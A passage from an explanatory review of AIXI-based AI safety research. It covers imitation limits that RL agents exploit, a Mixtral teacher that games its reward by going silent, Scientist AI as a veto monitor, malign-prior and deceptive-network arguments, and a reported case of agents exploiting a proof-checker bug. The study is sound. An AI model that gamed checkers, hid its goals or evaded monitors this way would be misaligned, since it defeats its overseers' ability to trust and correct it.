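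$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ and $b(a)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to action a. If the base policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) If the base policy would never take the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on divergence therefore rules out anything the base policy would never do.

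*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail because the base policy only imitates the people whom designers trust. Suppose those people would never sabotage a power station. A limited sample of their behaviour can't establish this, so an imitator trained on it gives sabotage a small probability. A second agent could copy the imitator exactly, with zero divergence from it. That agent would sometimes commit sabotage, so its divergence from the trusted people would be infinite.

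An agent that maximises reward would go further and look for such gaps. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, the imitator also considers a variant in which they behave that way until some event E and then do whatever maximises reward. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The variant's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and the search for a good plan. If that takes 30 bits, the imitator assigns the variants a combined probability of at least about a billionth.

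After E, the agent can therefore switch to maximising reward for the rest of its life while using at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, in total. Averaged over a million steps, this is about 0.00002 nats per step, which a designer who watched only the average would hardly notice.

More training data helps very little. The simplest event that hasn't yet happened gets harder to describe as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

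They also tested a version of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent that learned by RL played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher's reward depended on that score. The teacher's total divergence from Mixtral's own behaviour was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

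The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies that the program rated as neutral and worth 0.5. The 20-nat teacher used much of its allowance early on to establish this silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost no more of the allowance. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat teacher established silence less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as an automated judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's about 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's about 85% of the time.

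A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, whereas a policy in the theorem is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward. The experiment was also small. It used seven trained teachers, and the researchers discarded one because it had not learned to earn much reward. It does show that an agent that starts from a model of human behaviour can, within a fairly tight budget, end up doing something few people would do.

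Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.7, so it asks the person what to do in the remaining 30% of cases.

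If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within a certain divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. If the imitator is working as designed, the agent cannot do anything the person would never do. The imitator asks for help less and less often.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several networks trained in parallel could stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. They also admit that an agent tied to human behaviour would give up some of its potential, but they hope its performance would be "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

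### Objections to altered agents in general

Many of the proofs concern agents that no computer can run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reply that theory often comes first, since nobody could have thought of AlphaZero before minimax, the idealised method of searching every line of a game. This is a fair defence of the research, but the negative results probably apply to real systems better than the positive ones. If an ideally careful imitator leaves gaps that an RL agent can exploit, a less careful one probably leaves some too. Safety proofs are more fragile because an approximation may lack the property that made the original agent safe. The pessimistic agent is safe because it always considers a particular disastrous hypothesis, and a neural network that approximated it well in most situations might drop that hypothesis in the one situation where it mattered.

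Several designs also depend on a trustworthy person, who must be available to answer questions and must never cause the disaster the design is meant to prevent, even by accident. BoMAI needs a sealed room as well, and it stops earning reward when the door opens, so a company cannot use it to answer customers, trade or write software on the company's own servers.

Competition makes these drawbacks matter more. Many of the safeguards are settings that a developer can loosen gradually, by lengthening episodes, lowering pessimism or raising the divergence budget. Each change would make the agent more useful and might do no visible harm for a long time. Even a safe altered agent would not by itself stop a rival from building an unaltered one.

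Governments could change these incentives by prohibiting only unaltered agents. The ban that Cohen and his colleagues proposed in *Science* would already not cover a myopic agent such as BoMAI. Developers could then compete by improving the permitted designs, though inspectors would need a way to check how far ahead a trained system actually plans.

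## The case for building universal predictors instead of agents

Taking the planning out of AIXI leaves Solomonoff's predictor, which has no reward and only produces probabilities. Some researchers think people should build this predictor instead of AIXI, because good predictions could supply much of what people want from advanced AI, including diagnoses, forecasts and scientific theories. Inspectors would also not have to check how far ahead the machine plans, because it would not plan.

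*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for doing this. The proposed system, Scientist AI, is named after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world but not to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

### What Scientist AI would output

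Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short it is, much as AIXI's predictor weights programs. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the weighted theories.

Averaging over theories matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm according to one and a 10% chance according to the other. Scientist AI should output 50%. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping both theories, so the network might learn only the second and confidently report 10%.

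Scientist AI would also differ from a language model by treating a sentence as evidence rather than as something to imitate. Suppose half of all new drugs are safe, and a company calls its drug safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The company will call its drug safe in 0.475 + 0.4 = 87.5% of cases, and a good text predictor will learn that figure. Bengio and colleagues instead want the probability that the drug is safe given the company's claim, which is only 0.475/0.875, or about 54%.

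No computer can consider every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on questions generated from the world model. They compare this to learning Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. A program that knows the rules can generate as many practice games as its computer has time for. They therefore expect the answers to keep improving with more computation and to approach the correct probabilities in the limit.

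We can infer little about any particular machine from this limit. The network might never find the best theory, and Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every theory human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. Researchers had tried the training methods only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate risks, which would offer weaker assurances.

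### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues think an agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world to be dangerous. A completely paralysed person, for example, may be very intelligent and have strong wishes but cannot act on them. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

A goal, in this argument, is a preference for one outcome over another. A program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. It gains one if its designers count one kind of mistake twice as heavily as the other. A language model that has only learned to predict text also has no goal in this sense, though companies usually give it goals through further training.

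But a predictor can affect the world through the people who read its predictions. If its designers trained it for long-term accuracy in the real world, it could become more accurate by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by training it on a fixed set of data, where it could improve only by changing the network's parameters. The predictor would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan across several answers.

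Even an honest predictor may have more than one correct answer available when its answer affects the outcome. Suppose people ask how likely a bank is to fail. If the predictor predicts 5%, depositors leave their money in and the risk is 5%. If it predicts 90%, they withdraw their money and the risk becomes 90%. Either prediction would be correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives.

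The proposed solution is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. This question has one correct answer, but that answer may be less useful to a regulator who intends to publish it. Also, if the data make the imagined situation impossible, the condition has probability zero. The conditional probability is then the ratio 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

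These measures remove several known reasons for a predictor to behave like an agent. They do not guarantee that training will produce a network without goals, and Bengio and colleagues say this needs more research.

### Answering questions and vetoing actions

Silver and Sutton want a science agent that plans and runs its own investigations. Scientist AI would instead suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and people would carry them out. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment that gives opposite results under them shows which is right and provides one bit of information, while an experiment that gives the same result under both provides none. This approach would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, but people would decide which experiments to do.

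Bengio and colleagues also expect some developers to build agents despite the risks, and propose using Scientist AI to veto dangerous actions. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm under each plausible interpretation of the safety rules. Suppose an agent proposes to release a modified mosquito to fight malaria. The probability of harm might be 0.1% if "harm" means injury to people, but 20% if it includes lasting damage to an ecosystem. With a threshold of 1%, Scientist AI would block the release as long as it rated the second interpretation as plausible.

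Cohen objected to having a person approve every action because an agent could find a plan whose steps all looked harmless. A sufficiently good predictor could recognise where the steps were leading, which answers part of this objection. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor would have to be at least as capable as the agent. Even small permitted risks also add up. If an agent takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%.

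### How easily a predictor becomes an agent

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues admit this and say that preventing it would require laws and security as well as technical safeguards. Two universal agents show how little someone would have to add to a predictor to make it an agent.

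Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its environment. It gives a weight to each policy it might be following, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what it does. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\ Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of possible environments, and $\zeta$ is its mixture of possible policies. $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. AIXI searches through all future courses of action, but Self-AIXI improves only its next action. It then updates its predictions of its own behavior to reflect that improvement, which allows it to improve again.

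Suppose each round begins at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a green button that gives 1 and a red button that gives 0. If AIXI knew this, it would plan to go right and press green. Self-AIXI has to predict which button it would press. If it gives itself an 80% chance of pressing green, going right has an expected reward of 0.8, so it goes right. It then presses green, because green gives more reward, and becomes more confident that it will press green in future.

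If the agent initially gives itself only a 40% chance of pressing green, it values going right at 0.4, so it goes left. It never reaches the buttons, so it may never learn that it would have pressed green.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but they need to assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which excludes traps like this one. Roughly, this means that the agent's shortfall compared with the best policy doesn't grow too much when it leaves its usual path. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. In their tests, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

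The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be one of the policies it considers. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on predictions that depend on the whole set of policies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) use reflective oracles to address this problem. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The second paper suggests that Self-AIXI may resemble human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

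*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further with AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that doesn't model its environment at all. For each available action, it predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, though it occasionally acts at random instead.

AIQI learns from its own past returns, the total rewards that followed its earlier actions. The most recent returns are not yet known, because some of their rewards haven't arrived. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in turn. Each receives a return only every N steps, by which time that return is complete. AIQI also rounds each return down to one of M levels.

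Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. The guarantee holds with probability 1 in every environment for which AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of its returns. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 0.1 on the same scale. Then it is enough for AIQI to look 66 steps ahead, use 104 predictors and 1,000 levels, and act at random once in every 1,000 steps, though nobody knows how long learning would take.

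They also show that random actions can replace the questionable assumption about Self-AIXI. At the fork, an agent that sometimes acts at random would sometimes go right by accident, press green and learn that it presses green there. But like the curious agents that Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied, an agent that never stops acting at random will eventually try any dangerous action it keeps getting the chance to take.

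These results suggest that predictors and agents are not fundamentally different kinds of machine. AIQI differs from a predictor only in having an instruction to take the action with the highest predicted return. A programmer could add that instruction to a question-answering system in a few lines of code, so a predictor is safe only if people can control what others connect it to.

Another of Kim and Lee's theorems is somewhat reassuring. It shows that AIQI can fail badly if its data come from someone else's behaviour, because it then predicts the returns that person would get. If people at the fork pressed green only 40% of the time, an AIQI that learned from them would avoid the right-hand path, even though it could press green every time. So choosing the best answer from a predictor trained on human records does not necessarily produce an optimal agent. The system becomes much more capable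 when it learns from the results of its own choices, which is the feedback Bengio and colleagues want to prevent. Regulators might find it easier to prohibit such feedback than to decide whether a system has goals.

### Whether the universal prior is safe

Leaving out the planner would not help if the predictions came from something that planned. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this could happen to anyone who used the universal prior.

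The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including programs that simulate universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, treating the output of short programs as predictions. They could then try to influence those decisions by controlling what their own program outputs.

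To do this, they would guess which part of their universe the program reads as its output, and write accurate predictions there of the data those people will see. Each correct prediction would keep their program in consideration. When a decision mattered to them, they would write a false prediction instead.

Christiano thinks such programs may have enough weight to matter, because the honest explanation of the data may be surprisingly long. To predict what a camera will record, an honest program has to contain the laws of physics and also pick out that camera from everything in the universe. The simulated reasoners have fewer candidates to choose from, because they care only about cameras whose images inform important decisions.

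Suppose, using invented numbers, that the honest program needs 300 bits for physics and 250 to find and read the camera, for a total of 550. The rival also needs 300 bits for its universe, plus 60 to say where to read the output. Its reasoners have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, which adds the equivalent of 180 bits, for a total of 540. The rival is effectively 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the weight of the honest program. Correct predictions never change these odds, because both programs make them. But nobody knows the true lengths, and if the honest program needed only 530 bits, it would have the advantage instead.

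The limit on a universal predictor's total error doesn't rule out this deception, because in a complicated world it allows hundreds of completely wrong predictions. Deceiving people once might be enough, even though a program that confidently makes a false prediction loses all its weight, which prevents its inhabitants from deceiving anyone again.

One objection is that the reasoners could not do what the argument requires. They live inside a computable program, while the universal prior is uncomputable, so they can't run it to see what its users will predict. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a LessWrong discussion, says there would have to be a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since some methods of solving a problem are vastly more efficient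 than others. For example, someone can know that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them. The reply makes some influence conceivable, but it falls well short of showing that the reasoners could identify a particular camera and predict its images.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one, and therefore much less probable. This argument works if an agent is added to an otherwise correct theory, but not in Christiano's scenario, where the reasoners evolve from simple laws and the program that contains them may be shorter overall.

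Their other reply is more convincing. A practical predictor has limited computing power, and whatever it uses to plan a takeover it can't use to predict the data. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would take an enormous amount of computation. Scientist AI would therefore probably never consider Christiano's original scenario, though an ideal universal predictor would.

However, a neural network might contain a planner without simulating another universe. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which discusses Christiano's later work, describes how training might produce a network that pursues some simple goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. Such a network might stop predicting honestly once it expected that nobody would alter it again. This danger is more realistic than messages from simulated universes. Whether it is likely depends on which networks training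 tends to produce, which the description does not establish.

Some formal work suggests a partial defence against deceptive theories. In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied a system that estimates an action's risk as the highest risk predicted by any sufficiently plausible theory, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent judges plans. They proved that, with high probability, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided the true theory starts with enough weight. A deceptive theory could then not make a dangerous action look safe, because the estimate would still take into account the risk predicted by the true theory. But if the deceptive theory had 1,000 times the weight of the true one, the system would have to consider theories with less than a thousandth of its total belief, and would block some harmless actions because of them.

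This kind of caution is useful for deciding whether to veto an action, because people can usually refrain from it. It is less useful to a doctor choosing between two drugs for a dying patient when, according to some plausible theory, either could be fatal.

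## The case that AIXI says little about machines anyone will build

Supporters and opponents of building reward maximisers both draw lessons from AIXI, as do designers of safer agents and predictors. A sceptic can object that these lessons don't apply to real machines, because no computer can run AIXI, the claim that it is optimal depends on an arbitrary choice, and it can't represent itself as part of the world. Most of the evidence for these objections comes from AIXI theorists, who have also worked on replies.

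### An ideal that no computer can reach

Some problems that no computer can solve are harder than others. The easier ones include "limit computable" problems, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody may be able to tell when they have. For example, no program can always work out whether another program will ever finish. But a program can run the other one, answer "no" while it is still going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer ends up right, but someone who sees "no" after a year can't know whether it is final.

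Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer can't approach it and it is useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as usually defined is not limit computable.

One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good. Suppose a program estimates the values of going left and going right ever more accurately, and both true values are 0.6. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the program never settles on an action. Either action would be fine, but no program can always detect the tie. The other reason is that, when the horizon is infinite, the usual definition counts the rewards in a possible future only if that future never ends, and running a program for any length of time cannot confirm that it will never stop.

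Both problems can be solved. The agent can accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, such as 0.01, and switch only when another action looks clearly better, so that it eventually stops switching. It can also count each reward as it arrives, whether or not the environment ever ends. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with these changes is limit computable. This version still isn't computable, mainly because the agent doesn't know its environment. If it knew the true environment, and that environment never ended, a computer could find a near-optimal policy.

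Limit computability guarantees very little in practice, however. The obvious method is to run every program up to some length for some time, discard those that don't match the agent's history, plan with the rest, and then repeat with longer programs and more time. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, counting better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. Even if all of this growth helped the search, program length could increase by only about 3.3 bits a year, since 2^3.3 is about 10. A decade would add 33 bits, or about four characters of text.

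The best reply is that useful machines don't need brute force. Perfect chess is also out of reach, because it would require searching too many positions, but chess programs play extremely well by using good shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues use this example to argue that proofs of difficulty are often a poor guide to what a machine can do in practice. A more informative proof would show that a problem has no good approximate solution either, but researchers know much less about which problems are that hard.

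They add that, for many problems, finding an approximation and running it may be the only way to learn how good it is and how much computation it takes. So AIXI's being incomputable does not show that real machines will remain far below it. But nobody can work out from AIXI's theory how much computing power would make a machine similar enough to AIXI for the theory's conclusions to apply.

### An optimum that depends on the programming language

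The weights that AIXI gives to environments depend on the choice of programming language. This choice matters little for a predictor of computable sequences, because a different language changes its total number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount. It can matter more for an agent, because a predictor finds out the right answer whatever it predicted, while an agent can stay wrong about actions it never tries.

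Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI can behave when the language used to define its prior is poorly chosen. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever if it ever departs. In a suitably chosen language, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight in the prior. They call the result a dogmatic prior because the agent sticks to an arbitrary policy to avoid losing all future reward.

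Suppose the hellish environment has 10/11 of the agent's belief, AIXI's normal mixture of environments has the other 1/11, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes these weights. If the agent departs from the policy, the most it can expect per step is

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 1 \approx 0.09$$

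It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than this. For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per step on average, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. The agent sticks with the worse policy and never finds out that it could safely deviate. It abandons the policy only if the expected reward falls to about 0.09 or lower, because it then has almost nothing to lose.

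Designers can't easily exclude such languages by requiring a short translator to and from an ordinary one. In this example, a translator that runs ordinary programs in the dogmatic language needs only about four bits. A translator in the other direction is longer, but it may still be fairly short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter point out that the requirement also moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural languages by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the method gives no stable answer.

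A different bad language makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all its actions. For every environment in which left is rewarded and right isn't, this language has an equally short program for an environment in which right is rewarded and left isn't. It does this separately for each cycle, so what the agent learns in one cycle doesn't help it in the next. Leike and Hutter consider this language unnatural, partly because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has cycles.

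These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Legg-Hutter intelligence also depends on the choice of language, and an AIXI that uses one language can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another. In at least one language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the language, but every policy has it, including one that walks into a wall forever. Any rival policy must at some point act differently from this one. Some computable environment leads up to the first such moment, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that walks into the wall and 0 forever to one that does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

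One response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to an agent like AIXI, and its average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. But this requires taking actions that the agent believes are probably extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved that agents with a similar guarantee tend to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

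A more practical response is that nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic language by accident. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the choice of language may matter in practice, and that training a predictor or agent on as much relevant data as possible may remedy the problem. Companies already do this with language models, whose predictions come largely from their training data.

Leike and Hutter's results also apply to Bayesian RL agents in general, so they don't show AIXI is unlike real machines. They do show that a claim about what AIXI "would do" is incomplete unless it specifies the prior. Hutter expects AIXI to manipulate its teachers, but an AIXI with a dogmatic fear of manipulation might not. Cohen's argument that an agent would take over its reward already allows for this by assuming the agent has no large built-in bias against the idea that reward comes from the camera.

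A designer might try to exploit this by making an agent dogmatic about a harmless policy. But the agent would abandon that policy if it expected almost no reward from it, so it might become dangerous when its work was going badly.

### An agent that stands outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes the agent's actions as an outside input, so none includes the computation that chooses them. A real machine makes its choices on a computer that is part of the world and that other parts of the world can damage.

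The usual illustration is an AIXI-like robot that drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't know that its thinking happens there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped make this objection well known. AIXI can at least predict that its observations will stop, and Martin and colleagues showed that it treats this as a reward of 0 forever. But it would have to learn about the danger without dying, and its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path shrinks the longer it survives.

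Damage that changes the agent's choices is a harder problem. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 1 for each step to the right and 0 for each step to the left. It has one chance to pull a lever. Pulling it takes one step and earns 2, but jolts the robot's computer so that it always goes left afterwards. AIXI assumes it will keep choosing well, so it values pulling the lever at 2 + 9 = 11 and ignoring it at 10. It pulls the lever and gets only 2. Even if it later recovered and got another chance, it would not have learned from the mistake. None of its hypotheses predicts its own actions, so a series of unwanted steps to the left is not evidence for or against any of them.

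An obvious remedy is to use the universal prior to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI, and test it on an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. They show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never comes to assign a reliably high probability to the next observation matching the action, though a person would soon see the pattern.

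This failure may not be decisive, because the troublesome sequences are ones that no program can produce, and the agent might never choose them. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so they always add up to 1 also solves the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, although researchers had usually assumed it would fail.

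Another approach starts from a problem that arises when two AIXIs meet. Each considers only environments that are easier to compute than itself, so neither can include the other among its hypotheses. Letting one agent consider harder environments doesn't help, because that makes the agent harder to compute too. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, avoids this problem with the kind of oracle that theorists later used for Self-AIXI.

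A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the prediction. If the oracle always says "yes", the program prints 0, and if it always says "no", the program prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program is equally likely to print 1 or 0. The oracle may give either answer in that case, so there is no contradiction.

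Agents that use such an oracle can include themselves and one another among their hypotheses. Each agent can then give some weight from the start to the policies the others actually follow, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a limit-computable oracle of this kind exists. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because the agent is part of its world and is easier to approximate.

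The theory of agents based on reflective oracles still assumes unlimited computing power. This seriously limits it as a theory of machines that might improve themselves, because an agent that can already compute anything it needs has little reason to make its own program more efficient. Demski and Garrabrant also write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that these agents have "several major limitations".

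*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the approach further. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, which include the agents themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. The robot can then consider, as an ordinary hypothesis, that pulling a lever makes it go left, and it can learn from being jolted.

This changes how agents act toward similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it believes the copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$ from defecting.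 It should cooperate if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents eventually act almost as well as possible according to their own beliefs about themselves and others. The proof assumes that those beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they use a reflective oracle to construct universal agents whose beliefs do. They also show that the universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because a program describing two similar agents is shorter than one describing two unrelated agents. If this carries over to real machines, it supports Cohen's doubt that reward maximisers could safely guard one another, since similar machines might cooperate against people without having to communicate.

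These agents are part of their world, but they are not limited in the way a real machine is. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead treat an agent as a small part of a larger computation. One example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent would be a finite pattern on this grid, so however large it became, it would have less capacity than its world.

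They propose that such an agent should aim to keep behaving in new and complex ways that it can still learn to predict. By this standard, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, deep non-linear networks, the kind behind most of today's AI, struggled to keep this up, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. This is a reason to doubt that larger networks will steadily come to resemble AIXI, but not a strong one, because the task was artificial and the goal was not to maximize reward.

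### From AIXI to today's models

Genewein and colleagues reply most directly to the claim that AIXI is irrelevant. They place machines on a single scale of intelligence running from a typical person through superintelligence to AIXI. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. No machine can reach the end of the scale, but AIXI's theory sets a limit on how much any machine can learn from a given amount of data. They see little reason to think progress would stop near the human level.

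They connect this scale to language models through pretraining, in which a network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and is penalized according to the probability $p$ it gave the correct one. Measured in bits, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three. The total penalty is roughly the number of bits needed to store the text using the network's predictions. To reduce it, the network has to find patterns in the text, as Solomonoff's predictor does by weighing every program. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard pretraining as an approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale.

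They find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence with the present approach, provided researchers add abilities such as planning and continual learning. But they can't rule out that basic faults in the approach will soon become apparent. One possible fault is that most training data record what people did, so a model may not learn what would happen if it acted itself. They also compare AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build an engine.

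AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a network's design and training method rather than with the finished model. A finished model whose parameters no longer change may have much less in common with AIXI than the process that produced it does. Two predictors with similar average penalties can also disagree about rare situations. This matters for safety because the situations in which a machine could take control from people are likely to be rare or absent in its training data.

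A sceptic can accept all of this, because the fact that nobody has found an obstacle is only weak evidence that none exists, especially when the theory is so far from practice. The scale of intelligence also depends on the choice of language. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean the Legg-Hutter score literally, but without it "approaching AIXI" means little more than getting better at a wider range of tasks.

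### Which warnings need AIXI

The objections to AIXI weaken warnings about universal agents much more when the warnings rely on some special feature of AIXI than when they assume only a machine that plans well.

| Warning | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Beings in a simulated universe could manipulate a predictor | The universal prior and enough computing power to simulate whole universes |
| An agent with negative rewards would seek its own end | AIXI's way of treating histories that stop |
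| An agent that keeps exploring would end up destroyed or incapacitated | A guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable environment, which AIXI lacks |
| An RL agent would exploit gaps in an imitation of trusted people | An imitator that is unsure about new situations, and an agent able to find the gaps |
| An agent would take control of its reward from people | A long-term planner that pursues reward, can work out where it comes from and can defeat people |
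| An agent would behave well in tests and badly afterwards | A planner that recognises tests and expects to gain by waiting |

Only the first two warnings depend on features that real machines are likely to lack. The warning about exploration concerns a guarantee that designers can choose to give up. The last three would apply to a sufficiently capable machine even if the theory of AIXI did not exist. Cohen's example of the box and the camera needs only two hypotheses and a long enough horizon, and a real computer can easily handle both.

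Some differences from AIXI could make a machine more dangerous. Cohen expects an advanced agent to protect the computer that receives its reward, but an agent that didn't know it ran on a computer might not protect it. A network trained on text about computers and power cuts would be much less likely to be unaware of this.

Genewein and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which agents interfered with the system that judged their work, although nobody had designed them to resemble AIXI. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged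 a boycott.

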